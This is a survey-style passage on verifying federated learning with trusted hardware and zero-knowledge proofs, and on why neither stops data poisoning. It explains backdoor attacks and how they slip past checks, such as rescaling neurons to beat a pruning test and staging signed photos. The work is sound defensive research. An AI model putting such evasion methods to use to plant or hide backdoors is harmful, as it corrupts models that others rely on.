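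VerifiableFL divides each round into tasks, each of which runs in its own exclave. In a typical round, each client runs one task to train the model and another to add noise for privacy, while the server runs one to average the updates and another to produce the new global model. When a task finishes, the security processor signs a record containing the measurement of the task's code and hashes of its inputs and outputs.

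An auditor then joins the records into a graph. Task x connects to task y if the two have a hash in common, so that

out(x) ∩ in(y) ≠ ∅

where out(x) is the set of x's output hashes and in(y) is the set of y's input hashes. Suppose a client multiplies its update by a hundred after the noise task has finished. The averaging task records the hash of the enlarged update, which matches no output from the client, so the graph has a gap.

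### What an auditor can verify

Guo and colleagues list five claims that the graph can support:

- Every participant ran the correct code. An altered training program has a measurement that isn't on the auditor's list.
- Data passed between tasks unchanged. Any change leaves a gap like the one above.
- No participant skipped the noise task, and the server left out no client's update. In either case the graph may have no gaps, but its shape differs from that of an honest round.
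- Each client used the same dataset throughout. The training task checks the files against a Merkle tree and puts the top hash, mixed with a random value, into its record.
- Clients cleaned their data if the rules required it. The dataset used for training must match an output of the cleaning task.

These claims hold even if most participants are malicious and collude. They would expose model replacement by a client that edits its update or runs a different program. The last claim could also help defences such as ProtegoFed and SCRUB-FL, which fail if a malicious client skips the cleaning.

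None of the claims guarantees that the original dataset was free of poison, and Guo and colleagues do not try to detect poisoning from before training started. If a client commits to poisoned images in the first round and uses them in every later round, the graph is complete and every hash matches. The cleaning task would have to recognise the poison, but the graph shows only that the task ran.

A record also proves only that the code produced this output from these inputs at least once. A client could run the official training many times with different random choices and submit the result it liked best, unless the rules also fix those choices. This probably gives the attacker less power than editing the update, because every result would still come from the official program and the committed data.

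VerifiableFL detects violations but doesn't prevent them. An audit after training can stop people from using a bad model. To keep a bad update out of the average, the server would have to check the records in each round, which looks practical. In a test with synthetic records, an ordinary four-core virtual machine took 19 seconds to check 162 megabytes of records covering 100 clients over 1,000 rounds, or about 20 milliseconds per round.

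### Cost of the VerifiableFL prototype

Exclaves need firmware changes that only the processor's manufacturer can make, so Guo and colleagues emulated them on AMD SEV-SNP, which isolates a whole virtual machine. A virtual TPM (a software version of a chip that stores keys and signs measurements) replaces the security processor and signs the records from a more privileged part of the same virtual machine. They describe the resulting security as slightly weaker, but the signing key is probably back in memory that a side channel could reach, which is the main thing exclaves are meant to prevent.

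VerifiableFL was tested by training six models with four clients on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with some of the training on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. It reduced training speed by 5% to 11% compared with no protection. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the reduction was just under 10%, compared with less than 4% in ordinary confidential virtual machines. The extra slowdown comes from producing the detailed records. Signing a record took only 4 milliseconds, but the prototype also has to package the model and send it from one exclave to the next.

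Two other overheads depend on the data. Hashing one gigabyte took 0.7 seconds, and reading from the protected disk was 62% slower than from a normal one. Removing abusive text from the training data added 2% to the total time for GPT-2. In the same paper, Guo and colleagues dismiss zero-knowledge proofs of training as orders of magnitude too slow.

### Which clients have suitable hardware?

These results suggest that hospitals and banks with modern servers could train in TEEs today. Recent AMD server processors offer SEV-SNP. Intel's equivalent, TDX, appeared in some fourth-generation Xeon processors and is standard in the fifth. The H100 extends the protection to GPU memory, so training is no longer limited to the main processor.

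Casella (2025), in *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, tested TDX with three clients and two image models on Xeon servers without GPUs. With encrypted connections, 100 rounds took 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as without protection. In the earlier tests by Casella and colleagues, SGX took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. Most of the SGX delay came from Gramine, a software layer that lets unmodified programs run in an enclave. In one case, training took 121 minutes without protection, 213 with Gramine alone, 216 inside SGX, and 233 inside SGX with encrypted connections.

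TDX is faster partly because the whole virtual machine is inside the protected area, so the processor doesn't have to keep switching in and out. This also puts the guest operating system, all its applications and the machine's administrators inside. If the client is the suspected attacker, the server may distrust those administrators. The attested system therefore has to lock them out, or they could log in after the measurement and change the training.

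Zhang and Muhr wrote in 2021 that servers, PCs and mobile devices commonly have a TEE, but Intel has since dropped SGX from its newer desktop and laptop processors. Most phones have TrustZone, but training inside it is more difficult because usually only the manufacturer and its partners can install programs in the secure world, and its memory is small. ResNet-18, a modest image model, needs 43 megabytes for its parameters. Training it with Adam, a common optimiser, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each parameter, which brings the total to about 170 megabytes before counting the layers' outputs.

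PPFL, a system for mobile devices, gets around the memory limit by training one layer at a time in TrustZone. According to Casella and colleagues, this takes three times as long and affects the model's accuracy. In *Marshaled Learning*, Ding, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also try to fit large networks into TEEs with little memory. They report that computation takes one to three times as long as without a TEE, but they measured this on Azure's confidential virtual machines, not on phones.

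Sentinel runs only its recorder in the secure world, which makes it easier to fit on a small device. But training on the Raspberry Pi used between 600 megabytes and 1.5 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than many sensors have. The cheapest sensors often have no TEE either. Google's server-side training for Gboard avoids the problem because it needs no TEE on the phone.

### Leaving out clients without a TEE

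A server that accepts only attested clients also restricts whose data the model learns from. Small hospitals with old servers and people with old phones would drop out, and their data may differ from everyone else's. Suppose 10% of all users write in a certain dialect, but only 2% of those whose phones support attestation do. In a round with 100 clients, the expected number of dialect speakers falls from ten to two, and their influence on the average falls accordingly. The model may work worse for the excluded users, even if every participant trained honestly.

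Excluding clients that lack a suitable TEE can also help an attacker who is willing to buy the hardware. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 clients are malicious. If only 10,000 clients have a suitable TEE, and the attacker ensures that these include all 1,000 malicious ones, the malicious share rises from 1% to 10%. Attestation forces the malicious clients to run the official program, but they can still choose their data, and fewer honest updates remain to dilute the malicious ones.

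The server could also accept unattested clients and inspect their updates with a filter such as FLAME. An attacker would then decline to attest, so for those clients the server would again have to rely on an honest majority and on being able to see their updates.

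## Can a cryptographic proof replace trusted hardware?

A client without a suitable TEE could instead send the server a zero-knowledge proof, which needs no special chip. The client can prove either that its hidden update passes a public test, such as a limit on its size, or that the update came from running a stated training algorithm on a committed dataset. Tests of the update already work for small models, but an attacker can pass them and still plant a backdoor. A proof of training rules out many more attacks but requires much more computation.

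### Proving that a hidden update is small

Secure aggregation prevents the server from noticing when a model replacement attack enlarges an update a hundredfold. *RoFL* (2021) addresses this by making each client prove that its encrypted update is no larger than a limit B set by the server.

The proof has to concern the same numbers that go into the sum. Otherwise a client could prove that a harmless update is small and then submit a different one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), an overview of such protocols, describes how RoFL links the two with Pedersen commitments. To commit to a parameter change w, a client picks a random number r and calculates

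C = gʷhʳ

where g and h are public numbers and the arithmetic works as in Schnorr's protocol. Multiplying two commitments adds the values inside them, because the exponents add up. The server can therefore multiply all the clients' commitments and check the result against the total it receives, without opening any of them.

RoFL can limit either each parameter change or the length of the whole update. A limit on each change takes less work to prove, but it can still allow a long update. In a model with a million parameters, a limit of 0.1 on each change allows an update of length 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100. To prove a limit on the length, the client also has to commit to the square of every change and prove that each square lies in a permitted range. The range proofs are needed because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, the square of 10 is 0, so an update of 10 could appear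 to have length zero.

The proof system, Bulletproofs, produces short proofs, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The time to create and check a proof still grows in proportion to that number.

### How EIFFeL works

RoFL handles only size limits. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) also point out in *EIFFeL* that RoFL has to abandon the round if a single update fails, so one malicious client could keep stopping the training. Their system, EIFFeL, supports any test of a single update that the server can write as additions and multiplications. It removes the updates that fail and adds up the rest.

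EIFFeL relies on secret sharing. Suppose a client wants to hide the number 7, and the system must tolerate one malicious client. The client picks a random straight line that starts at 7, such as p(x) = 7 + 3x. It gives client 1 the value p(1) = 10, client 2 the value p(2) = 13, and so on. A single share reveals nothing about the number, because a line through that point could start anywhere, but any two shares determine the line. To tolerate m malicious clients, the client uses a polynomial of degree m instead of a line, so that recovering the number takes m + 1 shares. EIFFeL does these calculations modulo a large prime.

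Clients can add shares without knowing the hidden numbers. If somebody else hides 5 with the line 5 + 4x, client 1 receives 9 and client 2 receives 13. Client 1 adds its two shares to get 19, and client 2 gets 26. The line through (1, 19) and (2, 26) has the value 12 at x = 0, which is the sum of the hidden numbers, 7 and 5.

A round of EIFFeL has four steps:

1. Every client publishes a public key, and the server publishes the test.
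2. Each client splits its update into shares, along with a proof that the update passes. It encrypts each share for its recipient and posts it on a public bulletin board.
3. The clients check that their shares are valid and use them to calculate a short summary of each proof. The server combines the summaries and rejects any update whose proof fails.
4. The clients add up their shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the sum.

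The proof in step 2 is mostly about multiplication, since clients can check additions directly on their shares. Suppose the test contains M multiplications. The client constructs polynomials f and g whose values at 1, 2, …, M are the inputs of those multiplications, and a polynomial h whose values are the outputs. If every multiplication is correct, then h = f · g. In step 3 the server announces a random number r, and the clients use their shares to check that

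f(r) · g(r) = h(r).

If h is wrong, this equation can hold for at most 2M − 2 values of r. In the tests, M was below 40,000 and the calculations used a 56-bit prime, so a false proof had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

Malicious clients could also submit false summaries to get an honest update rejected. EIFFeL handles this with error correction. For example, if one of seven points on a line is wrong, the other six still determine the line. A client could also falsely complain that it received an invalid share. If at most m clients complain about a sender, the sender publishes the disputed shares for everyone to check. If more than m complain, at least one of them must be honest, so the server excludes the sender.

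The method works if the number of malicious clients, m, is less than ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋, where n is the total number of clients. This allows up to 32 malicious clients out of 100. It also needs registered keys, since one attacker could otherwise run most of the verifiers. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues allow for a server that tries to read the updates, but they assume the server applies the test honestly.

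### What EIFFeL can test, and at what cost

With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and updates of 1,000 numbers, a round took about 2.4 seconds. With 10,000 numbers, each client needed about 11 seconds of computation and 132 megabytes of traffic. Time and traffic grow in proportion to the length of the update and, for a fixed share of malicious clients, with the square of the number of clients.

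The largest model tested, the image classifier ResNet-20, has 273,000 parameters. Checking its updates in full would take each client about five minutes and 3.6 gigabytes of data per round. EIFFeL therefore compresses long updates to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves lengths and angles. On CIFAR-10, the compression reduced accuracy by about 7%.

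Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four tests. One limits the update's length, another limits its distance from an update that the server calculates itself, and two compare directions. In most cases they worked about as well on hidden updates as on visible ones. EIFFeL therefore accepts any malicious update that its test misses. The server also needs clean public data to set the thresholds, much as FLTrust needs its root dataset. In these experiments, the server had 10,000 examples.

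Krum and FLAME do not fit this scheme, because they compare the clients' updates with one another. BREA, an earlier system, runs a version of Krum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distance between every pair of updates. It was also about five times slower than EIFFeL with 100 clients.

### How much does a size limit slow an attacker?

Suppose 100 clients take part in each round, five of them are malicious, and no update may be longer than 1. The server takes a plain average, so each update can move the model by at most 1/100. If all five attackers push in the same direction, they move it by at most

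5 × 1/100 = 0.05

in one round. If five attackers take part in every round and nothing counteracts them, they can move it by up to 5 over 100 rounds. More generally, a attackers with a limit B need at least

nD / (aB)

rounds to move the model a distance D. If the nearest backdoored model is 0.4 away, the five attackers need at least eight rounds. Without the limit, one attacker could cover that distance in a single round with an update of length 40.

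Honest clients may pull the model back in the meantime, but the FL-WBC analysis found that honest training hardly corrects shifts in directions that do not affect the model's performance on honest clients' data. A careful attacker would look for such directions, and limiting an update's length does not restrict its direction.

The server could lower the limit. Halving it doubles the number of rounds the attackers need, but honest clients whose updates exceed the new limit then have to shrink them, which can slow down learning. The attackers can also compensate by doubling their number. Because the test is public, they can check that an update will pass before submitting it.

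### Proving the training itself

A proof of training is much closer to what a TEE offers. The client proves that it knows a dataset D, matching its commitment, for which

u = T(G, D, h, r),

where T is again the training program, G the global model, h the settings and r the random choices. The proof rules out the same tampering as training inside an attested enclave, and likewise does not rule out poisoned data in the committed dataset.

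The statement being proved has to fix every choice that could help an attacker. According to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, by Tan, Gascón and colleagues, existing protocols prove the whole training process, starting from the data and a random seed. If the server chooses the seed, a client cannot pick the best of several runs. The server should also fix the number of steps, since a client that trains ten times as long as the others may gain more influence.

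A training step is mostly matrix multiplication, which proof systems handle well. The sumcheck method reduces a claim about millions of numbers to a claim about the value of a polynomial at a single random point. Activation functions are harder to prove because they are not built from additions and multiplications. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

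Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, solve this by having the client supply two extra numbers for each input z, its absolute value z′ and a sign s, which is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. Let a be the output of the ReLU, and let e and e′ be the gradients at its output and input. The client then proves that

z = z′(2s − 1), a = z′s and e′ = es.

For z = −3, the extra numbers are z′ = 3 and s = 0. The equations correctly give z = 3 × (−1) = −3, a = 0 and e′ = 0. All three equations use ordinary arithmetic, and the server can check them together using one random number. zkDL also combines the proofs for different layers and training steps, because they repeat the same pattern.

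### What training proofs cost

Garg, Goel and colleagues published the first practical proofs of training in 2023, but only for logistic regression, a simple model without hidden layers. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which works for deep networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that works for language models with billions of parameters, but it does so by proving a different statement.

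| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | A full training run | 10 minutes, plus 62 minutes for commitments |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | One training step on 16 examples | About 15 minutes |
| zkDL | Eight-layer network, 10 million parameters | One training step on 64 images | Under 1 second |
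| zkLLMPoT | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | One evaluation on 512 tokens, no training | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 138 to 206 seconds for commitments |

The figures for Garg and colleagues come from a rerun of their code by Liang and colleagues.

Suppose a client has 2,560 images, as in the CrowdGuard experiments, and goes through them once per round. With Kaizen's batches of 16, a round takes 160 steps and 40 hours of proving. With zkDL's batches of 64, it takes 40 steps and less than 40 seconds. The gap is partly due to the different networks. Kaizen's VGG-11 is convolutional and reuses each parameter at many positions in an image, so it requires more computation than its parameter count suggests. zkDL also needs a GPU.

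Kaizen does give the server a small proof that is quick to check. The proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however many steps the client has trained. Its size and checking time stay constant because Kaizen uses recursion, in which each new proof also confirms the previous one.

### How zkLLMPoT reaches larger models

zkLLMPoT avoids the cost of proving the training by leaving it out of the statement. The trainer first commits to the finished model's parameters θ. An auditor then chooses test sequences S, and the trainer proves that the model achieves the value

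v = L(f(θ, S))

where f runs the model and L is a measure such as its average error in predicting the next word. The trainer cannot adapt the model to the test sequences because it has already committed to the parameters.

The proof does not cover the gradients, the optimiser or the training data, so the parameters could have come from any process. Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's and describe their system as more efficient for certifying the outcome of training. But the two systems are not interchangeable for a federated server that needs to check how a client trained.

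Proving the training of such a model would take far longer. If one forward pass takes 50 seconds to prove, the backward pass would take about 100, since it requires roughly twice the computation. A new commitment after each step would add 170 seconds. A thousand steps on single sequences would then take nearly four days. The 50 seconds is uncertain because Liang and colleagues added up times, some of them interpolated, for separate operations on artificial numbers instead of timing a complete proof.

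A backdoored model can also yield a valid zkLLMPoT proof with a score as good as a clean model's, unless the test sequences happen to contain the trigger. Liang and colleagues warn against reading a certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### A claimed proof that a model has no backdoor

In *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, Nguyen and Thai (2022) try to prove to the server that each client's local model has no backdoor. Each client runs a backdoor test on its own model and proves in zero knowledge that the model passed. Their theorem states that a model that passes the test has no backdoor.

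The test comes from a defence called pruning. The defender runs the model on clean data and removes the neuron with the lowest average activation, then repeats this until the model becomes less accurate. A neuron that responds only to a trigger stays quiet on clean data, so pruning should remove it early. Nguyen and Thai's test removes just one neuron, and the model passes if its accuracy then falls by a set threshold. (The algorithm's heading labels this result "backdoored", but the theorem and the rest of the protocol treat it as a pass, so the label is probably a mistake.)

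The proof of the theorem assumes that pruning always removes neurons in the same order: unused neurons first, then those that serve the backdoor, then those that serve the ordinary task. On that assumption, if removing the least active neuron reduces accuracy, no backdoor neurons are left. But an attacker who controls the training does not have to keep the backdoor in separate, less active neurons. If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, a model can pass the test with its backdoor intact.

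The theorem is also false as stated. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. The network's outputs stay exactly the same, but a different neuron may now be the least active. Suppose every neuron in a backdoored network responds at least slightly to clean data, and removing one of them would reduce accuracy by the required amount. The network can then be rescaled to make that neuron the least active, so that it passes the test with its outputs unchanged and its backdoor intact.

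Honest models can fail, too. Many networks contain neurons that contribute nothing, and removing one of them leaves accuracy unchanged.

The cryptographic proof also has weaknesses. The client simulates three parties that run the test together, commits to a record of what each one saw and opens two of the three records. A cheating client can escape detection up to two-thirds of the time, so the protocol repeats the process λ times to reduce that chance to (2/3)^λ. For a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, a proof with a 3% chance of missing a cheating client took about seven minutes. At the same rate, a proof with a one-in-a-trillion chance would take about 55 minutes.

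In the published algorithm, a hash of each repetition's commitments decides which records the client opens. Since the client calculates this hash itself, it could cheat and redo any repetition in which the opened records would expose it. Each repetition would take 1.5 attempts on average, so the repetitions add little protection. Hashing the commitments of all repetitions together would fix this if there were enough repetitions.

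Nguyen and Thai acknowledge that the zero-knowledge proof is not a defence in itself and can only be as effective as the test. Their experiments measured running time, traffic and ordinary accuracy, but not whether the test catches backdoors.

### Proofs compared with TEEs

For training, TEEs are far ahead of cryptographic proofs on speed and model size. VerifiableFL slowed the training of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, by just under 10%. Kaizen makes a training step on VGG-11, a model less than a tenth the size of GPT-2, about 9,000 times slower, assuming an ordinary step takes a tenth of a second. zkDL narrows the gap considerably, but its network is still small by current standards. Proof systems also calculate with whole numbers, so the client has to train with rounded values instead of floating-point arithmetic.

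Cryptographic proofs require less trust than hardware attestation. The server does not have to trust a chip manufacturer or assume that the client's owner cannot extract a key from the hardware. It relies instead on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and on software that it can run and inspect itself. A large quantum computer would break the Pedersen commitments that zkDL and zkLLMPoT use, because a client could then open a commitment to different values. It would also break most current attestation signatures.

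Trusted hardware and proof systems also fail differently. Someone who extracts the signing key from one TEE can fake reports from that chip, but other chips may remain secure, and the manufacturer can revoke the key. In a proof system, the more likely problem is a mistake in the equations. For example, if zkDL's equations did not force s to be 0 or 1, a client could set it to 100 and multiply a gradient by a hundred. Every client could exploit such a mistake without special equipment, and the false proofs would pass verification. A software patch could fix the mistake for everyone, but the server would still have to deal with any poisoned updates it had already accepted.

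EIFFeL has an additional point of failure because its clients hold shares of one another's updates. If m + 1 of them collude, they can reconstruct any honest client's update.

Some defences need a TEE however fast proofs become. A zero-knowledge proof hides data from whoever checks it, but whoever creates it has to know the data. In CrowdGuard, each client's enclave examines models that the client is not allowed to see, so a proof could not replace the enclave.

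If only some clients have a TEE, the server could combine the two approaches. Clients with a TEE would attest their training, while the others would prove that their updates stay below a stricter limit. With a limit of 0.2 instead of 1, five malicious clients without TEEs could move the average of 100 updates by at most 0.01 per round. Honest clients without TEEs would also have less influence, but the model could still learn from their data.

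## What if the code is honest and the data are poisoned?

An attested enclave and a proof of training both assure the server that the client computed its update u = T(G, D, h, r) by running the prescribed program T on some dataset D. Neither shows that D is free of poisoned data. A client can fill D with mislabelled pictures, run the official program and pass every check.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, which lets a company prove in zero knowledge that it trained a model on a dataset it had committed to. The paper lists ZKAudit's lack of protection against data poisoning as one of two major limitations.

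### The argument step by step

The objection to attested training has three premises:

1. A valid report or proof shows that the prescribed program ran on some input and produced this update.
2. Some inputs make that program produce a backdoored update.
3. The check accepts those inputs.

If all three are true, a valid proof is compatible with a backdoored update.

Premise 1 holds as long as nobody has broken the hardware or the proof system. Premise 2 holds because the program is designed to learn whatever connects the examples to their labels. If every striped car in D is labelled *bird*, the program will learn to classify striped cars as birds, and it cannot detect that the labels are wrong. Premise 3 holds for the designs covered so far, in which only the client has seen the client's data.

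However, this conclusion applies only to one client's update. The attacker wants a backdoor in the global model, and the server averages the poisoned update with many honest ones. So attestation could still help a lot if it leaves the attacker with a method too weak to survive the averaging.

### What enforced training rules out

With attestation, a client can submit only an update that T produces from some dataset, so it can no longer enlarge the update, change the loss function or edit parameters by hand.

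Attestation also rules out attacks that have little to do with training. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) describes "dictator" clients, which craft their updates to cancel everyone else's contributions while keeping their own. An honest run of the program would produce such an update only by an extraordinary coincidence.

If the code is honest, the remaining attack is data poisoning in the strict sense of *Mitigating Backdoors in Federated Learning with FLD* (2023), where the attacker has no control over the training or the upload. Many experiments labelled "data poisoning" give the attacker more control than this, so their results are harder to apply here.

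Enforced training can also limit the size of an update. Suppose the program takes K steps of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, and shrinks any gradient longer than C. No step can move the model further than ηC, so

‖u‖ ≤ KηC.

A client that goes through its 500 examples twice in batches of 50 takes 20 steps. With η = 0.01 and C = 1, its update cannot be longer than 0.2, whatever the data. This gives the server the kind of size limit that RoFL's clients have to prove separately.

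If the program does not clip large gradients, the attacker can use the data to recover some of the lost scaling. Wrong labels cause large errors, and an "image" with pixel values a hundred times the normal maximum can make the gradients even larger. The official program therefore has to check its inputs as well as run correctly. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, attestation stops a client from lying about its number of examples, but the client can still gain weight by copying each example ten times and truthfully reporting the new total.

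Because the program is public, the attacker can also run it privately on many candidate datasets and give the enclave the one that works best.

### How much weaker is an attacker limited to data?

In early tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a data-poisoning attacker needed 20% of the clients to match what model replacement achieved with 1%. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that attackers rarely use data poisoning alone, because averaging removes most of its effect.

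*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) is less direct evidence, because all its attackers enlarged their updates. The experiment used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. The backdoor could succeed with one attacker in every round (3.3% of clients), but it was less successful when fewer than 1% of clients were malicious.

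The server in that experiment could stop the attack by limiting the length of each update to 3. Most honest updates were shorter than 2. A client that ran the official program on poisoned data would probably send an update of about the same length as an honest one, so it could change the model even less than the attacker who failed. On this evidence, attested training looks like a strong defence.

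Newer results are less reassuring. Lian and colleagues trained image classifiers with 100 clients, ten picked at random in each round, and let the attackers take part for 200 rounds without enlarging their updates. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST, the malicious clients also trained for as long as the honest ones. About a third of the images in each of their batches carried the trigger. The official program could have produced very similar updates from a poisoned dataset, so these runs come close to testing an attacker who can only poison data.

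With a small convolutional network and no defence, a single attacker reached an average success rate of 41.5% on MNIST and 29.9% on Fashion-MNIST. Four attackers among a hundred clients reached 92.0% and 94.4%, although they supplied only 0.4 updates per round on average.

On CIFAR-10, one attacker reached 51.5% and four reached 87.0%. The malicious clients made six passes over their data per round and the honest ones made two, a difference that an attested program would prevent. In a preliminary run, four attackers making two passes still reached 72.7%.

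In a separate CIFAR-10 test from the same study, one attacker who submitted a single scaled-up update raised the success rate to at least 90%. The lone attacker without scaling reached 51.5% after taking part about 20 times. Enforced training would therefore make the attacker use more clients and rounds to do what one large update could do before. That would be expensive if each client needs a licence or a separate chip, but would add little expense for somebody who already controls thousands of phones.

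The backdoor also fades if the attackers leave, though an attacker who passes every check has no particular reason to do so. After 100 rounds with only honest clients, the success rate of the four CIFAR-10 attackers fell from 87.0% to 53.2%.

### Scaled attacks are easier to filter

These comparisons assume a server that only averages the updates. If the server uses a defence, scaling can hurt the attack because it makes the update stand out. *BackFed* tested both kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the clients malicious and a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger. In one set of tests, the attackers sent unscaled updates whenever the server picked them during 300 rounds. In the other, they sent scaled updates in a single round.

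| Server's rule | Attack success rate, unscaled updates over 300 rounds | Attack success rate, scaled updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% |

A server that already uses clipping or the trimmed mean gains little from attestation in this comparison, because those rules already stop the scaled attack. The unscaled attack still gets past them.

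By contrast, Krum did well against unscaled updates but badly against scaled ones, which resembled each other so closely that Krum treated them as the honest cluster. Attested training would prevent the scaled attack and leave the unscaled one, so it seems to combine well with Krum, at least for this trigger.

We should be careful when comparing the two attacks in the table, because they differ in more than scaling. The unscaled attackers had 300 rounds, while the scaled attackers had one. BackFed also gives its attackers full control of the training, even in the tests it classes as data poisoning. They could, for example, poison exactly 20 of the 64 examples in every batch, whereas an attacker who only supplies a dataset can control only the average share.

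### Backdoors on rare inputs

The results of the 2019 experiment and the one by Lian and colleagues seem to conflict on how much a few attackers can do without large updates. Differences in the honest clients' data may explain much of the conflict. In the 2019 experiment, honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the same writers, and training on them undid the backdoor. In the tests by Lian and colleagues, no honest client had any image with the trigger, so nothing in the honest data contradicted the backdoor.

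An attacker can get the same advantage without adding a trigger. *Attack of the Tails* introduced the edge-case backdoor, which uses genuine but rare inputs, such as digits written in an unusual way. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) notes that this backdoor, like a semantic trigger, works without anyone modifying the input.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and one in 200 honest clients, or about five in total, has a correctly labelled example of the rare input. The attackers are 2% of all clients, but they outnumber the honest clients that have such an example by four to one. If the server picks 100 clients at random for a round, the chance that it picks none of those five is 59%. A defence that relies on most clients being honest may therefore not stop a rare-input backdoor, whose success depends on which clients hold examples of that input.

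BackFed tested this on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits from 3,550 people, again with 10% of the clients malicious. With plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor reached a success rate of 91.6%, compared with 65.2% for the fixed patch. After the attack ended, the edge-case backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds, compared with 48 for the fixed patch. Krum cut the fixed patch's success rate to 0.2%, but the edge-case backdoor still reached 96.5%.

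Of the eight aggregation rules, only the robust learning rate stopped the attack, bringing its success rate to 0.0%. This rule can reverse a parameter's change when too few clients agree on the direction of that change. But it was hardly a usable defence, because a model trained with it classified only 27.9% of ordinary characters correctly, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging.

The advantage depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor was weaker than the fixed patch under plain averaging (46.6% against 58.2%), and Krum reduced it to 32.5%. Still, the FEMNIST result counts against pairing Krum with attested training, because a rare-input backdoor needs only examples and labels, which the client still controls.

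Measuring the program also could not distinguish this attack from an honest mistake, because a hospital that misreads a rare disease would submit the same dataset as an attacker who mislabels it on purpose.

### Committing to a dataset

The remaining option is to make premise 3 false, so that the check rejects poisoned inputs. The simplest step towards this is to make each client commit to its dataset before training starts, as in VerifiableFL, so that it has to use the same examples in every round.

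Requiring clients to commit to their data before they see any model should weaken attackers who adapt their data as the model changes, because they could not update the triggers in those data from round to round. The strongest triggers in BackFed's tests were dynamic ones, which attackers optimised using the current global model. On CIFAR-10, one such attack, IBA, had a 100% success rate against seven of the eight aggregation rules and 60.8% against the robust learning rate. BackFed did not test a version with frozen triggers, so we don't know how much strength the attack would lose.

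A commitment would not remove the threat entirely, because part of it does not depend on poisoning. The optimised trigger exploits weaknesses that a clean model also has, and it fooled the model on up to 60% of the CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers had poisoned anything.

A commitment also doesn't protect against examples that were already poisoned when the client committed to them. And it works poorly for clients whose data keep changing. A hospital can freeze an archive of scans for a month of training, but a phone keyboard is supposed to learn from what people typed yesterday. A system for phones would have to let clients add new examples, any of which could be poisoned.

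### Signed sensor readings

A commitment would be more useful if the committed examples had to come from a trustworthy source. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, review one way to do this. Some cameras now sign their photos under C2PA, a standard developed by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The signature covers a hash of the image and details such as the time and place, and the camera can keep the signing key in tamper-proof hardware.

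Suppose a training program accepts only photos with a valid camera signature. An attacker can no longer use a short script to add a red rectangle to a thousand ordinary photos, because every altered file would fail the check.

A camera's signature on an image shows only that the camera recorded that light. An attacker can stage the scene in front of a genuine, working sensor by sticking a real red rectangle on an object and photographing it, or by pointing the camera at a screen that displays an edited picture.

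Staging the photos may not take much effort. BackFed gives each client at most 500 examples. Poisoning 20 out of every 64 takes about 156 photos, and poisoning 5 out of 64, the proportion Lian and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, takes 39. Somebody could take those in an afternoon. The signed times and places might look suspicious, since an honest client's photos would probably be more spread out, but an attacker could spread the work over several weeks.

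The camera doesn't sign the label, either, so an attacker can label real, signed photos of striped cars as *bird*. A server could require a second signature from whoever assigned the label, as Zhang and Muhr assume that a hospital's authorised staff sign its records. This would make a named radiologist answerable for a diagnosis, which may deter fraud, but it wouldn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

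In next-word prediction, the labels are part of the text, because the correct answer at each point is the next word the user typed. A keyboard could sign a record of its key presses, so an attacker would have to type the poisoned sentences or build a device that presses the keys.

An attacker can even plant a backdoor without false labels. For example, a client's photos of birds might all contain a red rectangle, while none of its other photos do. Every photo is genuine and every label is correct, but the model may still learn to treat the rectangle as a sign of a bird. This is probably weaker than mislabelling, because the model can also predict the label from the bird itself, but neither signature would detect it.

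### Attested preprocessing

Camera signatures pose a practical problem even for honest clients, who rarely train on photos exactly as the camera saved them. Clients crop photos, shrink them and convert them to arrays of numbers, and after any of these steps the original signature no longer matches. Balan and colleagues identify this stage as one where current pipelines are not fully verifiable. Editing software that supports C2PA can sign the new version, but then everyone has to trust that software, and an attacker who compromised it could produce a valid signature for any image.

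An attested enclave could check the camera's signature on the original photo, shrink the photo and sign a record that links the hash of the original to the hash of the result. The training program would accept only results with such a record. VerifiableFL already links tasks in this way, so preprocessing could be one more task in its graph.

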